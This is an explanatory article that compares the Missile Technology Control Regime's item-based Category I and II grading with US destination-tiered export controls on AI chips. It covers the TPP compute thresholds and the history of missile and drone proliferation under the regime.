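# Graded export controls for frontier AI: missile technology categories and country tiers for AI chips compared

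## What does it mean to grade an export control by item and by destination?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and on what terms. States use them for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A graded control treats some exports more strictly than others. The strictness can depend on the item, so that a complete missile faces stricter rules than a missile part. It can also depend on the destination, so that a computer chip faces stricter rules when exported to China than when exported to Canada.

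The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an understanding among supplier states that dates from 1987, grades by item. The United States tried grading by destination for AI chips, the processors that train and run frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day). Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export controls, never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The text that did so, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still grades countries, though on other lines. (Since Executive Order 14434, US rules have used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI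 chip.)

Governments grade export controls because neither unrestricted trade nor a complete ban suits an item with both civilian and military uses. According to the MTCR, the technology in a space launch vehicle is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile, but its members say they do not intend to impede national space programmes. AI chips raise the same difficulty. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction. Similar chips also run the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, and the November 2026 rule exempts those systems from its new licence requirement for data centres.

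### The four parts of a control

A working export control needs an item definition, a list of destinations, a review policy and a set of exceptions. The United States keeps its item definitions in the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* divides into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The list covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment.

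Entry 3B993, on machines for making semiconductors, shows how the parts fit together. The entry first gives its reasons for control, which are regional stability and anti-terrorism (Federal Register, 2025). Each reason refers the exporter to another part of the regulations, which sets out the destinations that need a licence. The entry then marks as unavailable both the usual exception for low-value shipments and the one for shipments to a long list of mostly friendly countries. The item definitions that follow are narrow. One covers machines that can etch features more than 30 times as deep as they are wide and less than 100 nanometres across at the top. A machine that cannot do this falls outside that definition, regardless of who buys it. The review policy is in a separate section of the regulations, on regional stability.

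In US chip rules, "destination" covers both where the goods are going and where the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. Under the Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Covington explains, an application to send chips to Germany would have met a presumption of approval, or a presumption of denial if the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China. The foreign direct product rule also extends US licence requirements to items produced abroad using certain US-controlled software, technology, plants or equipment.

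To avoid naming countries afresh in every rule, BIS sorts them into standing groups, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sets out. Five of them matter for AI chips:

- A:1 contains the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine.
- A:5 contains close partners such as Canada, Germany and Japan. The supplement gives this group no title.
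- D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, among them Laos and Kazakhstan as well as China and Russia.
- D:4 contains countries that raise missile technology concerns, such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea belong to it with 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

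The country groups overlap, and rules often include some groups while excluding others. The October 2023 chip rule required licences for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6, a further list of partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so the requirement did not apply to it. Macau is not in D:5, which is why chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Macau and Country Group D:5". The State Department identifies the embargoed countries that belong in D:5, and its list prevails if it differs from the BIS list.

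### From approval to prohibition

An exporter is best off needing no licence. The next best option is a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying when set conditions are met. An exception still involves paperwork. For example, Covington notes that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small quantities of chips came with certification, reporting and notification duties.

Everyone else must apply for a licence, and officials assess each application under a review policy. The most lenient policy is a presumption of approval, which means the applicant can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse. The applicant must still file, disclose the buyer and wait. For a company planning a data centre, the wait may matter more than the risk of refusal.

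Under case-by-case review, there is no presumption of approval or denial, and the applicant has to make a case on the facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule also limits BIS's discretion by setting conditions. Among them, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The applicant must also show that the order will not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

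A presumption of denial shifts the burden to the applicant, who has to persuade officials to make an exception, and many firms will not think it worth trying. For its most sensitive items, the MTCR uses a stricter version called the strong presumption of denial, under which members refuse an export except on rare occasions and under set conditions. A policy of denial is stricter than an ordinary presumption because the decision is made in advance, and an applicant would need something close to a change of policy to succeed. The strictest control is outright prohibition, which leaves no point in applying. MTCR members prohibit exports of factories for their most sensitive class of missile, and the US Treasury's comprehensive embargoes on Cuba and Iran come close to prohibition for whole countries.

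These labels describe where a review starts. Besides approving or denying an application outright, officials may send a notice of intent to deny, return the application without action, or grant a licence with restrictive conditions. A company or trade group commenting on the first chip controls asked BIS to publish figures on each of these outcomes and on pending applications. BIS replied that, with limited exceptions, the law bars it from releasing such information unless doing so serves the national interest. Outsiders can therefore find the official starting point of a review much more easily than its outcome.

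Even so, changing the written policy can have large effects. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recent changes to the US controls could shrink the gap in chip performance that the controls create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

### Two axes

The two schemes look quite different in a table with items as rows and destinations as columns. The columns are the Diffusion Rule's country groups, and the table omits the special permissions that approved companies could obtain.

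| Item | Close partners | Most countries | Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR Category I (the most sensitive missile items) | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| MTCR Category II (everything else on the list) | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Diffusion Rule, most powerful chips | Licence exception or presumption of approval | Presumption of approval up to a quantity cap, then policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
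| Diffusion Rule, next class of chips | No licence | No licence for most; presumption of approval for those in D:1 or D:4 | Presumption of denial |

In the table, the MTCR's treatment of an export varies by item (down the rows) but not by destination (across the columns). Its members consider the buyer case by case, not through a published ranking of countries. Treatment under the Diffusion Rule varied mainly by destination. The rule also graded chips, as its two rows show, but the class of chip made no difference to the review policy for an arms-embargoed country.

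The MTCR has no counterpart to the quantity cap in the middle column. Its members consider what an item is and who wants it. A thousand AI chips in one building can do things that ten cannot, so the Diffusion Rule also had to limit quantity, which required a unit of measurement.

### Counting chips in TPP

The unit is total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

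The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying speed by bit length keeps a manufacturer from raising a chip's score just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. The speed must be the one for "dense" calculations. Data sheets often highlight a "sparse" speed that is twice as high, but a chip reaches it only when half the numbers are zeros, arranged in a set pattern.

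Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP of a current chip, Nvidia's B200, is about 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The newer B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic, performing up to about 15,000 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is up to about 15,000 × 4, or 60,000.

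The US rules use total processing performance (TPP) both to help classify a chip and to measure the quantity in an order. The strictest class of AI chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants calculate the aggregate by adding the TPP of each chip in the order. Dividing an aggregate threshold by the TPP of a given chip therefore gives the equivalent number of those chips.

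| Threshold | Aggregate TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: computing power a data centre may supply to companies from Macau or D:5 before a licence is needed | 12 million | about 760 | about 330 |
| Diffusion Rule: yearly small-quantity exception for one buyer | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 750 |
| Diffusion Rule: basic cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 22,000 |

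TechCrunch puts the 12 million threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA repeats and that agrees with the division above. The conversion is rough because TPP counts only arithmetic. Two chips with the same TPP can differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, and both affect how useful the chips are for AI.

### Conditions for grading to work

Grading by item requires a property that officials can measure and that tracks the danger. Range and payload do this fairly well for rockets. Total processing performance (TPP) is just as easy to calculate for chips, but chips keep changing. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a threshold that once covered only exceptional chips will cover ordinary ones within a few years unless officials keep raising it.

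Grading by destination also assumes that an item will be used in the country it is exported to. Smuggling defeats that assumption for any kind of goods. With chips, it can fail even if the goods never move, because a customer in one country can rent computing capacity in a data centre in another. BIS used to advise that selling such access fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from it.

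A refusal also achieves little if the buyer can order an equivalent from another supplier. A member of Congress relayed this complaint about the first chip controls, saying that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the restricted exports. BIS answered that it shared the concern about acting alone.

Applying such grades to frontier AI raises three questions: whether officials can identify and measure what is most sensitive in it, whether that part would stay with the users they approved, and whether the states able to supply it would set the same grades.

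## How does the Missile Technology Control Regime separate Category I from Category II?

The MTCR's two categories go back to a list that seven governments negotiated in secret in the 1980s. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists four events that alarmed American officials about rocket work in countries new to the field: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its SLV-3 space launcher in 1980, and a German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) dates the start of the negotiations to 1983. On 16 April 1987, the United States announced that it had adopted a common export policy with Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom.

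The policy consists of the Guidelines (eight short paragraphs on how to treat an export) and the Annex (the list of controlled items). The White House (1987) gave a commercial reason for sharing both, which was that no supplier would then gain or lose business against the others. Ozga reports that the new restrictions were virtually identical to those the United States already applied, so the agreement in effect extended American policy to six other suppliers.

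### One list, 35 licensing systems

Because the MTCR is not a treaty, it places no legal obligations on its 35 members, called partners. Russia and South Africa joined in 1995, and India joined in 2016. The regime has no secretariat or inspectors. The French foreign ministry circulates the documents, and when one partner doubts another's conduct, the two governments discuss it.

Partners must reach consensus to change the Guidelines or the Annex, or to admit a new partner. A single objection can therefore block a change to the line between Category I and Category II. But each government writes the Guidelines into its own law and decides its own exporters' license applications, and no member can veto another's exports, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* points out.

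National implementation also takes time. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit office of the four main export control regimes, found that some members took as long as a year to write agreed list changes into national rules. Until they did, a buyer could look for a supplier still using the old list.

### Why 500 kg and 300 km

The regime's founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. They needed a definition of "nuclear-capable" that officials could apply without knowing what a buyer planned to put on the missile, so they chose the ability to carry 500 kg over 300 km.

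The 500 kg weight threshold came from intelligence analysts. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) reports that they agreed a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much, because early designs are crude and heavy. Accounts differ on the origin of the 300 km range threshold. Wolfsthal traces it to the range of the Soviet-designed Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. A Canadian government release that Ozga cites relates it to distances in most of the regions where a state might consider using nuclear missiles, and also describes it as a convenient and achievable figure for an international control. These explanations are compatible, and the Canadian one also reflects the founders' need to choose a number they could all accept.

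The definition left out crewed aircraft, although they too can deliver nuclear bombs. Wolfsthal thought including them was a worthy goal but still too "hot" for Western states, which sold such aircraft. China, whose own air force was ageing, worried more about its neighbours' fighter-bombers than about their missiles.

In 1992 the partners agreed to extend the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, effective January 1993. This weakened the link between the threshold and the danger, because chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter than 500 kg. Any measurable threshold will have the same problem if the danger it stands for changes. The partners kept the Category I threshold and added a rule about intentions. If a government judges that a buyer means to use any missile or Annex item to deliver a weapon of mass destruction, it should apply the strong presumption of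 denial, whatever the item's category. The Arms Control Association considers judging intentions harder and more subjective than denying a specific capability.

### What belongs in each category

Category I consists of the first two items in the Annex. Item 1 covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The rockets include ballistic missiles, space launchers and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere. The aircraft include cruise missiles and target and reconnaissance drones.

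Item 2 covers the main subsystems of such vehicles: rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, engines, guidance sets, systems for steering the exhaust, and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Some of these have their own thresholds. In the Annex of July 1994, which accompanies the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), a guidance set qualifies if it can achieve an accuracy of 3.33% of the range or better. At 300 km, that means half the payloads land within 10 km of the target. The standard is undemanding, presumably because a nuclear warhead can do great damage without landing close to its target.

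That Annex also allowed a government to treat some subsystems as Category II when they were designed for less sensitive uses, such as guidance sets for crewed aircraft or re-entry vehicles for non-weapon payloads. The exporter had to obtain a statement of end use, and the quantity had to suit that use. This rule set no quota for any country.

Category II covers everything else in the Annex, including complete rockets and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far, and a long list of materials, components and machines, most of which have other uses. One entry in the 1994 Annex covers solid-propellant vacuum mixers that hold 110 litres or more and have at least one off-centre mixing shaft. A complete missile that cannot reach 300 km is in neither category, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, although the rule about intentions still applies to it.

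| Export | Category | Starting point for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Plant for making Category I items | I | Ban |
| Complete rocket or drone able to carry 500 kg over 300 km | I | Strong presumption of denial |
| Major subsystem, such as a rocket stage or guidance set | I | Strong presumption of denial |
| Complete rocket or drone with the range but not the payload | II | Case-by-case review |
| Propellants, avionics, test equipment and similar items | II | Case-by-case review |
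| Any listed item or any missile that officials believe is for delivering weapons of mass destruction | I, II or neither | Strong presumption of denial |

Under the Guidelines, officials should also examine the technology for designing or producing a listed item as closely as the item itself, as far as national law allows. The Annex exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. Since 2003 the partners have also required "catch-all" controls for unlisted goods. An exporter needs permission for such goods if the authorities have warned that they may be for a delivery system, and an exporter who knows that they are must report it.

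### When a system contains a Category I item

Under the Guidelines, a system that contains a Category I item is itself Category I. This rule is meant to prevent a buyer who cannot obtain a Category I engine directly from buying a smaller, otherwise permitted rocket that contains one and removing the engine. A sounding rocket that can carry only 200 kg normally falls below the Category I threshold, but it becomes Category I if its maker fits a Category I guidance set.

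An exception applies when the buyer cannot separate, remove or duplicate the item. Officials have to consider copying as well as dismantling, because an engineer might still learn how to build another engine from one that would break if removed.

### Denial regardless of purpose

Partners apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports "regardless of their purpose", according to the Guidelines on the MTCR's website. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) called for a strong presumption of denial without mentioning purpose, and the 1993 version added the phrase.

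The addition matters most for space launchers. Members promise not to impede national space programmes only as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, and a launcher above the threshold almost always could. The MTCR annex handbook (2017), produced by the US government to help licensing officials, states that a space launcher can serve as a ballistic missile once it has a weapon payload and different guidance algorithms. A country that wants such a launcher for weather satellites therefore faces the same strong presumption of denial as one that wants a missile. Ozga lists disputes over peaceful transfers among the regime's weaknesses.

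The Guidelines prohibit outright only the export of production facilities, because a state that buys a factory can keep making missiles instead of being limited to the number it bought. The Annex defines a production facility as equipment and specially designed software "integrated into installations" for development or production. A single machine tool does not meet that definition, although it may appear elsewhere on the list. The ban applies "until further notice", so the partners could lift it by consensus without rewriting the rest of the policy.

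Governments may approve other Category I exports only rarely, and only on two conditions. First, the recipient's government, not just the company placing the order, must make binding promises about the item. It must promise to use the item only for the stated purpose and to seek the supplier's consent before modifying or copying it, or passing on the item, a copy or anything derived from it. Second, the supplier's government must take responsibility for all steps needed to keep the item to its stated use. This continuing duty gives governments a reason to approve few exports. In 1994, Wolfsthal described the American supply of Trident II missiles to Britain as the one glaring exception to members' practice of not exporting ballistic missiles.

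### How officials review Category II

Most work under the regime concerns items that are neither missiles nor major parts of them. For these, officials weigh six factors:

- concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient state's missile and space programmes
- how much the export could help to develop a delivery system
- the end use, including the recipient's assurances
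- any relevant multilateral agreements
- the risk that the item will reach terrorists, a factor that the 1987 and 1993 versions lacked

Suppose a company wants to sell a propellant mixer from the 1994 list to a chemical firm abroad. The factors favour approval if the recipient state has no missile programme and the firm can explain why it needs the machine. They favour refusal if the state is building solid-fuel missiles and the firm shares an address with a rocket institute. The Guidelines do not weight the factors or set a deciding score, so two careful governments could reach different answers.

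If an export could contribute to a delivery system, the supplier must again obtain assurances about use and resale from the recipient's government. MTCR partners have also agreed to seek a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it will be. They also seek an explicit assurance that the item will not help to develop or produce a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction and, where possible and necessary, consent to an inspection after delivery.

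### Trading payload for range

A rocket flies farther with a lighter payload because the same engine and fuel accelerate it to a higher speed. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a combination of range and payload just outside Category I and leave the buyer to change the warhead. To prevent this, the Annex requires governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload.

The regime's definitions depend more on what a system can do than on how its maker advertises it. Item 1 covers rockets "capable of" the stated performance, and under the Annex's terminology a product can be capable of a purpose even if nobody has configured it for that purpose. Range means the maximum distance a rocket can travel with full tanks, on the trajectory that carries it farthest, in still air. Officials ignore operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link, and for drones they count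 a one-way flight. A drone offered for missions 200 km from base therefore has a range of at least 400 km, because it must be able to fly home. A ballistic missile's payload includes the explosive, the arming and firing mechanisms, removable supports and any decoys.

China and the United States disagreed over whether China's M-11 missile belonged in Category I. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China argued that this fell short of the 300 km threshold. The United States replied that the M-11 would exceed 300 km with a 500 kg payload, which is still enough for Category I.

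A rough calculation supports the American position. The range of a short-range ballistic missile grows approximately with the square of its speed when the engine burns out. That speed, in turn, grows with the natural logarithm (ln) of the missile's full mass divided by its mass after burning its fuel. CSIS's *DF-11*, a profile of the missile family by a Washington think tank, gives a launch weight of 3,800 kg. Suppose that this includes the 800 kg payload and 2,200 kg of propellant. The missile then weighs 1,600 kg once the fuel is gone. With a 500 kg payload, the two masses fall to 3,500 kg and 1,300 kg:

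New range ÷ old range ≈ [ln(3,500 ÷ 1,300) ÷ ln(3,800 ÷ 1,600)]² ≈ (0.990 ÷ 0.865)² ≈ 1.31

New range ≈ 280 km × 1.31 ≈ 367 km

| Configuration | Payload | Range | Meets both Category I thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 800 kg | 280 km | No, 20 km short |
| With a lighter payload | 500 kg | about 367 km | Yes |

The propellant figure is an assumption, but any value from 2,000 to 2,500 kg gives a range of about 360 to 380 km. The estimate ignores air resistance and any redesign that a lighter warhead might need, so the true range could well be lower. CSIS lists a range of 280 to 300 km and a payload of 500 to 800 kg for the basic model. If the longer range goes with the lighter payload, the missile just meets the threshold, which is "at least" 300 km.

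Range can also be traded for payload. The annex handbook gives the example of a launcher that its maker rates for satellites of less than 500 kg. Reaching orbit takes far more speed than flying 300 km, so the same rocket might carry more than 500 kg over 300 km and qualify as Category I.

Even with a numerical threshold, the United States and China had to negotiate over how to measure the M-11 missile, and they left the result unstated. The United States imposed sanctions on China in August 1993 for selling M-11 components to Pakistan. It agreed to lift them in October 1994, when China accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" determines whether the Guidelines cover it. But Wolfsthal notes that Chinese officials never acknowledged that this principle covered the M-11.

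### Membership without a country tier

The Guidelines do not rank countries. They apply to exports to "any destination" outside the supplier's jurisdiction, and the MTCR states that they do not distinguish between partners and non-partners. Partners are not entitled to buy missile technology from one another or obliged to sell it.

The recipient still matters, because several of the six review factors concern its programmes and promises, and governments decide for themselves whom to trust. Ozga found in 1994 that US law required end-use guarantees from every country except Canada, while some other members assumed that a fellow partner was less likely to misuse an item and gave it easier access. Brockmann and colleagues find that suppliers consider a recipient's membership when assessing licence applications. Some national policy has since become more explicit. According to Sandler, Travis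 & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, a US memorandum of January 2025 allows more flexibility on certain Category I exports to partners with strong export controls. These differences by destination come from national governments, not from the Guidelines.

Each member can block changes to the Annex and veto new applicants, and it receives other members' intelligence on missile programmes and advice on catching smugglers. Applicants need an effective export control system. According to the Arms Control Association, US policy also requires new members that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to give up ballistic missiles above the Category I threshold. The United States made an exception for Ukraine, which kept its Scuds when it joined in 1998.

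States may also follow the Guidelines without joining the regime. Since 2014, a government has been able to register as an "adherent" without anyone's approval by notifying the French contact point in writing that it will control everything in the Annex, including later changes. Adherents have no vote on these controls. The MTCR lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents.

### Sharing denials

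Partners notify one another when they deny an export, to make it harder for the buyer to turn to another supplier. The notices go through the French contact point, at first on paper and since 2006 or 2007 through a protected database called ePOC. Partners also use ePOC to report missile programmes of concern and attempts to buy items illegally. According to Ozga, members in the early years occasionally gave notice of planned Category I exports too, as a courtesy.

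The notices support a "no-undercut" policy. If Germany refuses to sell a listed item and notifies the others, a partner that receives a request for it should consult Germany before considering the export. Germany can then explain its refusal, which may be based on intelligence that the other government lacks. Consultation also protects the German company from losing the order to a competitor whose government did not know of the refusal.

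The other government must consult Germany before approving the sale. It may still approve after hearing Germany's reasons, and the regime has no penalty if it does. The policy also depends on prompt reporting. GAO found in 2002 that not all members of the four regimes shared complete and timely information on their licensing decisions, and that only the Wassenaar Arrangement set deadlines for doing so. A denial reported after a rival has shipped the goods comes too late to stop the sale. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because the partners keep their exchanges confidential.

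## Has the presumption against Category I exports held?

The strong presumption of denial has held fairly well for ballistic missiles but not for large drones, which the United States now reviews much as it reviews fighter aircraft. This judgement rests on which missile programmes ended or continued and on the few sales that became public, because MTCR partners keep their licensing decisions confidential.

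### Programmes that ended and programmes that continued

The usual example of success is Condor II, a two-stage ballistic missile that Argentina developed with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. Its designers wanted it to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km, and relied on engineers and parts from West European companies. As the regime's founders tightened their export controls, those parts became harder to get. The United States also pressed Argentina to stop, and Argentina gave up the missile in the early 1990s, shortly before joining the MTCR in 1993.

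The Arms Control Association adds that Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or eliminated missile or space launcher programmes. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, counted only four countries considering intercontinental missiles in 2012 (Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan), down from roughly a dozen in the late 1980s. He attributes the decline only partly to the regime. The Cold War had also ended, wars between states had become rarer, and governments found large missile forces harder to justify. Technical barriers alone do not explain why some countries gave up their missiles, since several of them went on developing space launchers.

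The four countries on Karp's list all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km while the regime was in force. North Korea's programme grew out of the Soviet Scud, which about a dozen countries already had in 1987. According to Karp, the regime's negotiators had given up on stopping the spread of Scuds before they announced the regime. North Korea, which was outside the regime, used Scud technology to build the larger Nodong and passed it on to Iran and Pakistan, where the Nodong became the basis for the Shehab-3 and the Ghauri.

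But members also bore some of the blame. Karp cites an analysis that found North Korea still relied on Russian missiles and technology after Russia joined the MTCR in 1995. He also cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made exhaust vanes, which steer a rocket, were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010.

Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, is the best-known sceptic. His *Beyond the MTCR* (2003) assessed the records of the regime and of a voluntary code of conduct on ballistic missiles that many states signed in 2002. He concluded that together they might temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but could not stop it from eventually succeeding.

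In *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, Graham and Mistry (2006) supported that view by counting the countries that had missiles of different ranges. More than 25 countries had short-range ballistic missiles, most of them with a range of about 300 km. Five countries besides the recognised nuclear powers had built and tested intermediate-range missiles: Israel, India, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. In an interview for the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005), Mistry said the North Korean and Iranian programmes were far too advanced for technology denial to stop.

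This kind of tally cannot show how effective the regime was, because nobody knows how many countries would have built missiles without it. Karp's comparison with the 1980s comes closer, but it cannot separate the effect of export controls from that of the end of the Cold War. Even articles published by the Arms Control Association disagree. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* says the spread of such missiles "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree", while another article calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

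Karp and Mistry disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think denial slows a programme but fails against a state willing to pay and wait. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the regime's founders expected it only to delay programmes until states could build a more complete regime. Delay can still be decisive if a government changes its mind in the meantime, as Argentina's did.

### Trident, Black Shaheen and engines for India

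In 1982, five years before the regime began, the United States agreed to supply Britain with Trident II, a submarine-launched missile that carries nuclear warheads about 7,000 km and falls well within Category I. Later American policy made an exception for programmes with this kind of history. Van Diepen, a former acting head of the State Department's non-proliferation bureau, describes the policy in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. Under the policy, which dates from 1993, the United States would not encourage another member's military missile programme unless it had already supported that programme before 1987. A member that started later, such as Italy or Australia, did not qualify. In practice, the United States generally exported only to the British and French strategic programmes.

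Britain and France drew a complaint when they sold the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. They calculated its range for flight at sea level and argued that it was less than 300 km. The United States calculated a range of more than 400 km at altitude, where thinner air creates less drag, and therefore considered the sale a violation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the partners responded in 2002 by standardising how they calculate the range of cruise missiles. The present definition uses the flight path that carries a missile farthest, which favours the American method. The change did not undo the sale, and the regime has no penalty for such a sale.

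In 1991 the Soviet space company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to make them. Neither the Soviet Union nor India belonged to the MTCR. India wanted the engines to launch communications satellites, and Indian officials pointed out that a cryogenic engine makes a poor missile engine because its fuel boils away in storage. The United States nevertheless treated the sale as a Category I transfer and in 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations under its own law.

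Russia gave way in 1993, selling India finished engines but withholding the production technology. This compromise resembles the Guidelines' distinction between missiles and the factories that make them. India then developed a cryogenic engine itself and first flew one successfully in 2014. The denial probably delayed India's space programme by many years, but it did little to restrain India's missile programme, which by 2014 included the solid-fuel Agni-5, with a range of about 5,000 km.

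### Missiles that stop just short of the line

A fixed threshold gives manufacturers a design target. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, although its own forces use a version that flies much farther. India and Russia developed the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, and for years gave its range as 290 km.

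| Missile | Advertised payload | Advertised range | Category on those figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | 480 kg | 280 km | Neither |
| BrahMos, original version | 200 to 300 kg | 290 km | Neither |
| BrahMos, longer-range version | 200 to 300 kg | about 450 km | II |

The United States argued that China's M-11 belonged in Category I because it could trade spare payload for range. The same argument would not put the Iskander-E in Category I, because its payload is only 480 kg. A lighter warhead might carry it past 300 km, but that would make it a Category II missile, and a 500 kg warhead would shorten its range.

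This holds only if the export version is physically limited, for example by a smaller motor. If software alone keeps the missile from flying farther, the longer range would count under the Annex's test of what a system can do.

Designing missiles to fall just below the Category I threshold can mean that the rule is working. A buyer of the Iskander-E gets a less capable missile than the Russian army has, and the regime's purpose was to keep longer-range missiles from spreading. But a missile with a range of 280 km can still reach many capitals from a neighbouring country, and its export is not subject to the strong presumption of denial.

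India joined the MTCR in June 2016, after Italy had blocked its application the previous October. In March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 km. Membership changed the politics of Russian help, because Russia was now assisting a fellow member. It also meant that what Van Diepen calls the traditional US prohibition on Category I exports to non-members no longer applied to India. Membership did not change how the Guidelines applied to India, since they give members no right to buy from one another. The longer-range BrahMos belongs in Category II anyway, based on its advertised payload.

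India kept its long-range ballistic missiles when it joined, although it is not one of the recognised nuclear-weapon states that US policy exempts from giving them up. China had applied in 2004, when it was already promising to follow the Guidelines, but the United States vetoed its application. American officials distrusted China after its missile sales to Pakistan and feared that admitting it would dilute the regime's standards. Karp considers the veto a lost opportunity. China remained outside the regime and soon became a large exporter of armed drones.

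### Large drones under a missile rule

In 1987 most drones were either one-way targets for testing missiles or scouts with a very short range. They seemed closer to missiles than to aircraft, so the founders put them in the same item as cruise missiles. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann available from Al Majalla, describes the result. A modern military drone can stay in the air for hours or days and then return to base, as an aircraft does. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, carries about 1,700 kg and flies well over 1,000 km, which puts it in Category I.

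The United States therefore sold few of them. Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* lists the buyers of American armed drones as Britain, Italy, Spain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium, all NATO allies. The UAE, which had struggled to buy the best American models, bought armed drones from China instead. So did Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Uzbekistan, according to ThePrint. Turkey also failed to obtain American drones and built up its own industry, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*.

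China had three advantages as a seller. As a non-member, it was freer to choose its customers. It also claimed that its export models fell just below Category I, so that even a member could have sold them after a case-by-case review. Finally, its drones were cheaper. Inkstick puts the CH-4 at about 75% of the cost of a Reaper.

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) examined whether security threats, the type of government and the desire for status could explain which countries pursued or obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. The type of government had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies both to pursue and to obtain armed drones. The researchers attribute this change to China's entry into the market, which made drones easier to get, especially for non-democracies.

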